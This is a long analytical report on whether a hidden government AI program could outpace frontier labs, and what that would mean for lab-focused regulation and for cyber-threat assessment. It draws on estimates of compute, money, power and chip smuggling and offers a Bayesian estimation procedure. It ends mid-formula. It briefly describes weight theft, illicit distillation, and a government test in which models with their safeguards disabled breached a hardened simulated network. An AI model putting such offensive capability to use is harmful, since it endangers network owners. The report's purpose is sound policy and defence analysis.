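# What a hidden state lead in AI would mean for rules built around AI labs

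## Lab-centered governance and the possibility of a hidden state lead

A small number of companies train AI models at or near the highest publicly known level of capability. Policy writers call these companies frontier labs, and the usual American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The group changes as the technology does. Third Way, a US think tank, counted seven frontier models when it wrote its explainer on the subject, and expected the list to keep changing as developers train stronger ones.

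Lawmakers have written most of their rules for advanced AI with frontier labs in mind. This lab-centered governance consists of rules, tests and agreements that place duties on the labs, on the assumption that they build the most capable AI. A secret state program is a government effort to build or run advanced AI whose existence or capability is not public. Such a program could overtake the labs without outsiders knowing, and regulators could then enforce all their rules without covering the most capable system.

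### Why lawmakers aim at a few companies

The argument for lab-centered governance starts with the cost of frontier AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a Washington nonprofit, limits its proposed federal rules to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because it thinks the most salient risks are concentrated among them.

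Compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, made those developers easy to identify. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, and often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. For some years, capability rose fairly predictably with training compute. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, this let regulators forecast roughly what the next model would do and concentrate on the large companies that could pay for the compute.

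Five kinds of rule recur. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer; SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set it at 10^26 operations. Pre-release testing lets government evaluators test a model before the public can use it, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A published safety plan explains which severe harms a developer looks for and how it would prevent them. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Security duties require a developer to protect its systems from theft, especially its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington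 think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found that all nine include a published safety plan.

Training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of a model's capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that does extra computation while it works on a question, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They propose regulating the firm instead of the model, with duties that begin once a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set figure. That would cover small but powerful models from big companies, but it would also make the law depend more on the builder being a company with accounts that a regulator can inspect.

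AI companies have more advanced models than the ones their customers can use. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organization, before or without public release. In August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), OpenAI was selling GPT-5 while holding back, for several more months, a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics contest. Fortune (2026) noted that many governance proposals left out internal deployment. A state agency whose model beats every public product may therefore still trail a lab's internal model.

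### Three ways a state can be ahead

People who suspect that the government is secretly ahead in AI may have different situations in mind, and each one causes problems for a different part of the rules for labs.

A state may have built a better general model than any lab has. Some Americans have urged their government to try. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for such an effort on the grounds that the labs could be right that superintelligence is close, and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of them. It also cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. If such a project succeeded in secret, no company would have trained the model, so no company would owe a safety plan, test or incident report for it. Regulators would also set their thresholds by the second-best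 system, believing it to be the best. Stricter enforcement against the labs would not fix this, because the rules would not cover the state's project.

A state may instead have a lab's model earlier than the public does, or with fewer restrictions. Some early access is openly declared policy, such as the US executive order of June 2, 2026, which the law firm Paul Weiss describes as setting up a voluntary 30-day government review of very capable models against benchmarks that may stay classified. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily shut off access for everyone. An agency that kept a testing copy during such a withdrawal would have had a model that the public could no longer use.

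In that situation the lab still trained the model, and the rules on training, security and safety plans still applied. But those rules don't cover how the model is used. Evaluators who test the public version, with its refusals and monitoring, learn little about a copy that runs without them, and even less about one that an agency has retrained on secret material. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) mentioned a report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data.

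Third, a state could lead in one narrow field while trailing everywhere else. Code-breaking is the natural candidate, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) has worked on it in secret for decades. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

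If these cryptographic weaknesses have always existed, the NSA may have found them first. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls this "the question underneath all of this" and concedes that only people with classified access can answer it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency has known for at least eleven years of a computationally demanding attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic. Wang's evidence is that the NSA dropped such a curve from its approved list in 2015 and in its December advice still treated the algorithms on that list as sound for the time being. This evidence is thin, because a cautious agency would prefer larger keys with or without a secret attack.

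A hidden state lead in a narrow area such as code-breaking leaves most rules on general models intact, but it can cause the people who apply them to misjudge risks. To decide how dangerous a lab's code-breaking result is, and how urgently to warn the public, an evaluator must compare it with what others can already do. If an agency has secretly had the same attack for a decade, the evaluator will underestimate what others can do, and the agency has a motive not to correct the mistake. The agency's mathematicians could have found the attack without AI.

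Outsiders are also losing published results to compare against. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described AI-found attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. By December the company was withholding its methods. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that the NSA was considering requiring labs to give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI. Such a rule would give the state a narrow lead over everyone except the lab that made the discovery.

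### Two cases, at home and abroad

For policy purposes, there are two cases. In a hidden state lead, a secret state program has AI more capable than any frontier lab's models, including unreleased ones. In a state lag, every secret state program is behind the frontier labs or depends on their models. An agency with early or unrestricted use of a lab's model is still in a state lag, even if it is far ahead of the public. So is an agency that leads only in code-breaking, because both definitions concern general capability. But an agency that trained a lab's model past anything the labs had would have a hidden state lead.

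It matters just as much whose state it is.

| | One's own state | A rival state |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden state lead** | Regulators police companies while another part of the same government runs something stronger. | Domestic law cannot touch the strongest system. Intelligence and international agreements are the remaining tools. |
| **State lag** | Rules on labs cover the making of the strongest models, including those that agencies borrow. Government use is the gap. | Rules on labs cover the strongest models, and a lab's security helps decide how far behind the rival stays. |

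Legislatures, courts, budgets and inspectors with security clearances provide ways to control one's own state, at least in principle. The usual obstacle is a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defense or intelligence uses of AI from a law. These clauses are broader in some laws than in others.

None of those means works on a rival. Governments can sign an agreement with a rival, but it might then run a covert project, a secret program that breaks an international agreement its government has joined. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping its word. It may rest partly on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, interception and other remote methods of checking on another state.

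A rival state whose program lags behind can still catch up by copying. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of illicit distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. They had allegedly used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude. A secret state program could use the same method. A source in the Geo News report said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. With a gap that small, a single theft of model weights could matter more than a year of the rival's own research.

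More than one cell of the table can apply at once. A country's own agencies may depend entirely on its labs while a rival's secret program is ahead of both. A policy that suits the domestic situation would then rest on false assumptions about the foreign one.

### What each side can point to

People who think that rules for the labs cover the frontier can point to the money and hardware involved, which are hard to hide, and to the US government's recent conduct. In December the NSA and its partner agencies said that American companies had developed the models with the new mathematical abilities and had brought the agencies the cryptographic discoveries. The NSA also asked the labs to stop their AI-powered cryptography research. According to the sources in the Geo News report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused it, though VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*,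 found it unclear whether every lab had complied. This conduct suggests that the NSA depends on the companies to learn about the frontier, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because an agency with a secret lead would also have reason to credit the companies in public and ask them to stop.

The opposing view, that capability could advance unobserved inside states, draws on the same episode. VandeHei reports that the government and the labs had been discussing the matter privately since the summer and kept it secret for months. He adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them, an arrangement he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". So a government can keep consequential facts about AI quiet even when several large companies know them. But a conversation is much easier to hide than a data center, and nothing in VandeHei's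 account indicates that the government has a better model than the labs do.

States also have resources that companies lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defense, and secure computing environments among the things no private firm can replicate. These resources make a state lead in narrow areas plausible, but they give less support to the idea of a general lead, which has so far depended on chips and on researchers whom the labs also want.

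More efficient methods could change that. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research may find designs that need far less training compute. They raise this as a problem for thresholds, but a program that needs fewer chips is also easier to conceal. The two positions therefore disagree about how much compute a general lead now takes. If it still takes data centers on the scale the labs build, a secret program would have to hide construction, power use and chip purchases from everyone who watches for them. If better methods have cut the requirement to what a government already owns for other purposes, outsiders might see nothing unusual.

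## Estimating whether a secret state program could be ahead

To train the world's strongest general model, a program needs money, chips, electricity, researchers and good algorithms. Governments can hide some of these much better than others. An analyst can roughly estimate how much of each a program would need to match a frontier lab, and how much of that it could hide.

### Money

The most ambitious public calculation is *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published in July by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It estimates what the US government could train if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landing. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program peaked at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

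Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second in the first year and 30 percent more in each later year. All the chips then run for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles their output:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

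The result is proportional to the budget, so the Manhattan Project's share would give about 6 × 10^28 operations. As a check, they also projected that if existing sales trends held, the United States would have AI chips equivalent to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest training run known at the time, xAI's Grok 3 at about 4 × 10^26.

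These are not estimates of what a secret program could do, because Berg and Ho assumed that the government would pool the private sector's chips and have ample money and political support, and they took no firm position on secrecy. Their Apollo budget also slightly exceeds the $230 billion a year that they expected all American buyers to spend on AI hardware, and a secret project could hardly buy that much while the labs went on buying too. Private industry has since reached the same scale without a national project, so a state that wanted an Apollo-sized program would now have to match the spending of the whole American industry. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI investment at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

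The secret government spending on AI that has come to light is much smaller than what Anthropic has committed to spend. The New York Times reported that a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for US spy agencies won approval in May 2026. Anthropic's commitments for future spending total about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to a stock-market filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

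Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because the $9 billion is a single request for chips, while Anthropic's total covers purchases and leases that run to 2045. In a later version of the filing, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the total is slightly higher, and $70.7 billion of it is due within 12 months. That $70.7 billion is a fairer comparison with the $9 billion, though a lab pays rent every year, while an agency keeps the chips it buys. The $9 billion can also be compared more fairly with what Anthropic has already spent. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that includes salaries and the cost of serving customers.

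Keeping up with the labs would take tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments can hide single-digit billions for a while. The public hears only about the secret requests that leak, so the $9 billion request is better read as a minimum for what American agencies spend than as a maximum. But a program costing tens of billions would need several requests of that size every year, and several times as many suppliers, officials and builders would know about them.

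### Chips

If all the money went on hardware, $9 billion would buy roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a round figure that is good enough for what follows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025, at about $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, $9 billion buys about 257,000 chips. One year of the 30 percent improvement that Berg and Ho assume raises this to the equivalent of about 330,000.

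Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the largest labs' AI chip use at the end of 2025 from financial filings, analysts' reports and the labs' statements about electrical power.

| User | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
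| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| *What $9 billion might buy* | *about 300,000* | |

A secret program has no customers to serve, an advantage the table does not show. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to answer users' requests and the other half for research and training. To match only the research and training half, a state would need about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or three times what $9 billion buys.

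On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 300,000 chips would perform between 2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, five to eight times the Grok 3 run. The approved request could therefore fund a larger training run than any known in mid-2025. But the labs have since added computing capacity. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis alone at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about eight times the agencies' purchase.

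Ownership of AI computing power has shifted from the public sector to companies. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer belonged to Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. Pilz and colleagues collected public records of 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent. The United States had about 75 percent of the total and China 15 percent. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

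The supercomputer dataset is built from public records, so it leaves out secret machines, and it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The 71 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because Epoch AI starts from the number of chips that manufacturers sell and then works out who has them. If an agency bought chips through a front company, they would still appear in the world total, but under the wrong owner.

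That method leaves some chips unaccounted for, and a state could have hidden chips among them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, implies a world stock of around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If five companies owned 71 percent, everyone else had a little over 6 million. Much of that belongs to known owners such as SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. Sales data alone therefore can't rule out a hidden stock of several hundred thousand, or even a million, but they do rule out ten million unless a state made the chips itself in an unknown factory.

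A hidden stock of AI chips also falls behind quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An agency that secretly matched a lab's computing power one year would have to make a much larger secret purchase the next year to keep up.

### Electricity

OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The pooled national project in Berg and Ho's calculation would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They thought the government could supply it by giving the project priority access to gas turbines and existing power plants, though it could not do so secretly.

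Smaller programs are easier to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders estimate a site's power capacity from cooling equipment in satellite images, from building permits, or by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws. About 80 percent of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the institute's data-center map covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

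At the density of the largest American sites, 100 megawatts supports 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. The chips from the $9 billion request would fit into three or four 100-megawatt sites, a size that outsiders often miss. Matching the research half of OpenAI's compute would take seven to eleven such sites. Splitting training runs across sites makes training harder but not impossible, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this because no single location has enough power. Electricity limits a very large secret program more clearly than any other physical input, but it does little to rule out one a third the size of a lab's research effort.

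### Researchers

It is much harder to estimate how many people a program needs. Chips and money alone do not produce a model, which Berg and Ho give as a reason to doubt their own timetable. A large increase in scale requires sequential trial runs, which they suggest is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort than expected.

Intelligence agencies have long concealed what their employees do, but they have less experience training frontier models. Most people with that experience work at the labs. A state could recruit some of them. If it recruited enough to overtake the labs, many of their former colleagues would know they had left, even if nobody knew what they were working on.

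AI that does research could reduce the number of people a secret program needs. At present, though, an agency would have to get that AI from a lab, so it would be behind the labs until it trained something better.

### Algorithms

Algorithms are the easiest input to hide, because an idea draws no power and doesn't have to be bought from a supplier. They could also most easily make up for a shortage of the other inputs. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an older Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given language-model capability about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

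This rate gives a rough idea of how far ahead in algorithms a poorer program would have to be to match OpenAI. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute used for research was about three times what $9 billion buys. To make up a threefold gap, a program needs about 1.6 doublings, so its methods would have to be about 13 months ahead of OpenAI's, or between 8 and 22 months over the plausible range. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. If its research compute also tripled, the gap would be ninefold and the program would need a lead of about two years.

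A secret program has the advantage that it can read everything the labs publish while publishing nothing itself, so it starts from the public state of the art and adds whatever it discovers. But the labs also keep their best methods secret, and they have more opportunity to find them. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A program with a third of the chips can run perhaps a third of the experiments. It could still get lucky or employ someone brilliant, but a lead of one or two years in the labs' own specialty would require more than one lucky result.

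The estimate is also least reliable at this point, because an average rate of improvement is little help in predicting a sudden discovery. If someone found a method that cut the cost of training a hundredfold, the calculations about money, chips and electricity would no longer matter.

### The estimate for China

A rival state faces the same requirements, but American export controls restrict China's chip supply, and smuggling makes that supply hard to measure.

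*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the unknown quantities and collects the results. It modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large numbers of servers and send some of them on to China.

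Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. For the first, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

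The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. The share of smuggling that comes to light is even less certain. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

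China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. If the central estimate of smuggling is right, smuggled chips brought the total to roughly 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone used. A secret Chinese program that matched the half of OpenAI's compute used for research would take nearly half of China's AI compute. Even at the top of the smuggling range, it would take almost a third, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers would have to share the rest.

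The smuggled chips are also scattered. Some came in lots of a few hundred, and one order of 2,400 was for a maker of electrical appliances. The state could collect them, but only by taking them from companies that had paid a high price.

Chinese chip manufacturing does not yet offer a way around this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's chips also need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2. At that rate, a program of 870,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1.8 gigawatts. Legal chip sales could increase China's compute faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three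 million exported Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

These totals may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers, which American rules generally allow. Even an accurate count of a country's chips would not show who is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know this without something like a rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers. A secret Chinese program of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents is therefore quite possible. For one to exceed the American labs on compute alone, several independent estimates would have to be far off in the same direction.

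### The best case for a hidden lead

A government that wanted to lead in secret would look for shortcuts, because copying a lab input by input would be foolish. Four shortcuts deserve serious consideration.

Only better algorithms could produce a general lead with almost no outward trace. To gain such a lead, a program with the chips from the $9 billion request would need methods one to two years ahead of the labs', and physical evidence can't rule out that it has them.

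A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. If the model is a lab's best unreleased one, the thief is level with that lab on the day of the theft. To get ahead, the thief must improve the model faster than the lab does, with fewer chips and without the people who built it. Secret data might help in particular subjects, but any lead in general ability would probably be short, because the lab would already be working on the successor when the theft took place.

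Requisition is the most practical route for the United States. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without new power plants. The government would not have to take chips from the labs, because a lot of computing power is in other hands, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out. The five labs in the table used about 6 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents. An order to the big cloud companies for one million H100-equivalents would take about 6 percent of the rest, and would give a program more compute than the half that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. Customers might notice only that capacity had become scarce, but executives and engineers at several companies would know that the government had taken it. The program would also still need the researchers.

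Choosing a narrow field lowers the requirements for a lead the most. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of that size about once a day. An agency that used all of these chips for code-breaking or interpreting intercepted signals might devote more compute to that purpose than any lab would think worthwhile, especially while the labs have paused their own code-breaking research.

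### Which kinds of lead remain possible

The figures count most strongly against the possibility that a state has secretly built its own equivalent of an AI lab and trained a better general model than any lab has. Known secret funding would have to be at least three times larger, and a program large enough to win on compute would be hard to power and staff without being noticed. This is as true of China as of the United States. The evidence is not quite proof, because a long secret lead in algorithms would not show up in any of these measurements. The American government could also get the compute within months through a large requisition, so an estimate made in December 2026 should not be trusted for long.

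They are almost no help in judging whether an agency has a lab's model early or with fewer restrictions. That kind of access requires an agreement, an order or a theft, and enough chips to run the model. The $9 billion request fits this kind of access at least as well as an attempt to train a rival model, because agencies need their own chips to use AI on secret material.

A secret state program could also lead in one narrow field, and a lead in code-breaking is plausible. The known budget covers the necessary compute, the sites could be small, and the agencies have specialists and data that the labs lack. Measuring chips and electricity cannot confirm or rule out such a lead.

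## Assessing threats when the most capable program may be unseen

Security agencies have to warn the public about attackers whose AI they may never have seen. They usually base their assessments on frontier lab models, which they can test, and assume that hostile states have nothing better.

### How analysts use lab models as a ceiling

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network has strong security controls, and its builders planted no weaknesses in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

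*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months on the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

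Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day. It said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It could give this advice without having caught a hostile state using such a model, because the test had shown what a hostile state might soon be able to do.

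Other governments reason in the same way. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), NCSC New Zealand infers that malicious actors will exploit more software vulnerabilities, and do so faster, because frontier models can find them. British ministers also relied on AISI's tests when they wrote to business leaders in April 2026. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites the institute's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

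The security firm NCC Group states the underlying assumption: "Broadly, defenders have access to better AI". It reasons that attackers have to hide what they are doing, while defenders can openly use the most capable models. This argument is plausible for criminals who would have to send their requests to a lab's servers, but weaker for a state that runs a copy of a model on its own chips.

The real attacks the NCSC has seen so far fit the assumption. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no new capability from their tools. But these are only the attackers whom victims noticed. A state with a much better model would probably use it on a few valuable targets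 and try not to leave traces, so the NCSC's sample is better evidence about ordinary attackers than about the most capable one.

A ceiling is also a poor guide to when attacks will come. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

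### Why the ceiling holds if states lag

In a state lag, the best lab model is by definition at least as capable as anything a hostile state has. A state that steals a model's weights gets only that model, and distillation usually produces a weaker one. Either method can bring the state closer to the best lab model's capability, but not above it.

Theft and copying greatly affect the timing, though. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, a Chinese agency could have a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra around February 2027 without stealing anything. With stolen weights, it could have one immediately. A defender who has to plan for theft should therefore assume that the lab's test result describes a threat that already exists.

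The ceiling is reliable only if evaluators switch off the safeguards, as AISI did, because a thief can remove them. Evaluators must also test the strongest models that exist, including unreleased ones. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its December results cover only OpenAI's models, and a spy might find a stronger model on another lab's servers.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker uses a model together with tools and a program that directs it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and benefits if the threat looks large, but the technical point is sound. A state hacking unit can supply a borrowed model with knowledge of secret software flaws and help from experienced people. Together they could break into a network that the model could not breach alone, so even an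 upper estimate of the capability of a state's AI understates what its attacks can do.

A test that models always pass also cannot show the upper limit of their abilities. The two Astra models' perfect scores show only that they can do at least what the test requires, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed a limit on what it could do. AISI will need a harder network before it can again say what the best models cannot do.

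### Why it fails if a state leads

If a state secretly leads in AI, it can do at least what the best lab model can do, and nobody outside can tell how much more.

Suppose a hostile state had secretly built a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra while GPT-5.6 Sol was still the best that any lab had. An evaluator who ran Sol on Zero Energy would have seen it fail and might have told companies that well-defended networks were safe from unaided AI. That advice would have been wrong, even though the test measured Sol accurately. Analysts who later found a skillful break-in would probably have attributed it to a large team of human hackers, since no known AI could have done it, and so would have missed the evidence that the advice was wrong.

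If a state's hidden lead is narrow, such as one in code-breaking, tests of lab models are a poor guide to the threat in that field only. They may still be a good guide to the threat from, say, automated hacking.

Testing lab models cannot show whether a state has a hidden lead. Intelligence agencies have other evidence. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) assesses threats to 2028 using classified intelligence together with industry, academic and open sources. People outside the agencies have less evidence, but they can still reason about the question systematically.

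### A procedure for estimating an unseen lead

An analyst should first write down the exact claim. "China has a secret AI program" is very likely true and not very interesting. "China has a secret model more capable than any lab's" is a much stronger claim, and evidence for the first barely supports it.

The analyst next sets a prior, which is the probability they give the claim before looking at the new evidence. Estimates of chips, money and power are a reasonable basis for the prior, and they point to a low one for a general lead. The prior for a narrow lead should be higher.

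Then the analyst lists signs that a lead might produce and asks how likely each would be with and without a lead. A sign is useful only to the extent that those two probabilities differ.

| Sign | Why a hidden lead might produce it | Why it may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchases through unusual buyers | Training a leading model takes compute | Agencies also buy chips to run existing models |
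| Heavy power use at a closed site | Large training runs take electricity | Ordinary data centers and factories use it too |
| Researchers who stop publishing | They may have joined a secret program | Labs keep their methods secret for commercial reasons |
| Defensive moves that make sense only if an attack is known | A state protects itself from what it has learned to do | The state may be cautious, or a company may have warned it |

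The last sign can be the strongest, because a state with nothing to hide has little reason to make an expensive change that protects it only from an unknown attack. But real cases, such as the NSA's decision to drop an elliptic curve in 2015, are rarely that clear.

To update on a sign, the analyst divides the probability of seeing it if the state has a lead by the probability of seeing it if the state doesn't, then multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. If a state with a lead would suddenly replace its own encryption 60 percent of the time, and a state without one would do so 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 3. A prior probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, so seeing the sign raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

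A second sign with the same ratio would raise this to 32 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. Chip purchases and power use usually aren't independent, because one new data center accounts for both, so multiplying their ratios would count the same data center twice.

Finally, the analyst should state how confident the estimate is, separately from the probability. British intelligence assessments, such as the NCSC's January 2024 assessment of AI and cyber threats, tie terms like "highly likely" to set ranges of probability. On the standard British scale, "remote chance" means up to 5 percent and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent. An analyst might write that a hidden general lead is a remote chance, but with low confidence because nobody knows how often a search would find one.

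### What it means to find nothing

Most searches for a hidden lead will find nothing, and people disagree about what that proves. That depends on how likely a hidden lead seemed before the search and how likely the search was to detect a program if one existed.

With a 5 percent prior, a hidden state lead exists in 50 of every 1,000 possible worlds that fit what the analyst knows. A search with a 70 percent chance of detecting a real program finds 35 of the 50 and misses 15. The search comes up empty in those 15 worlds and in the 950 where no lead exists. A lead therefore exists in 15 of the 965 worlds where the search finds nothing, or about 1.6 percent.

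In general, if *p* is the prior and *d* is the chance of detection, the probability of a lead after an empty search is

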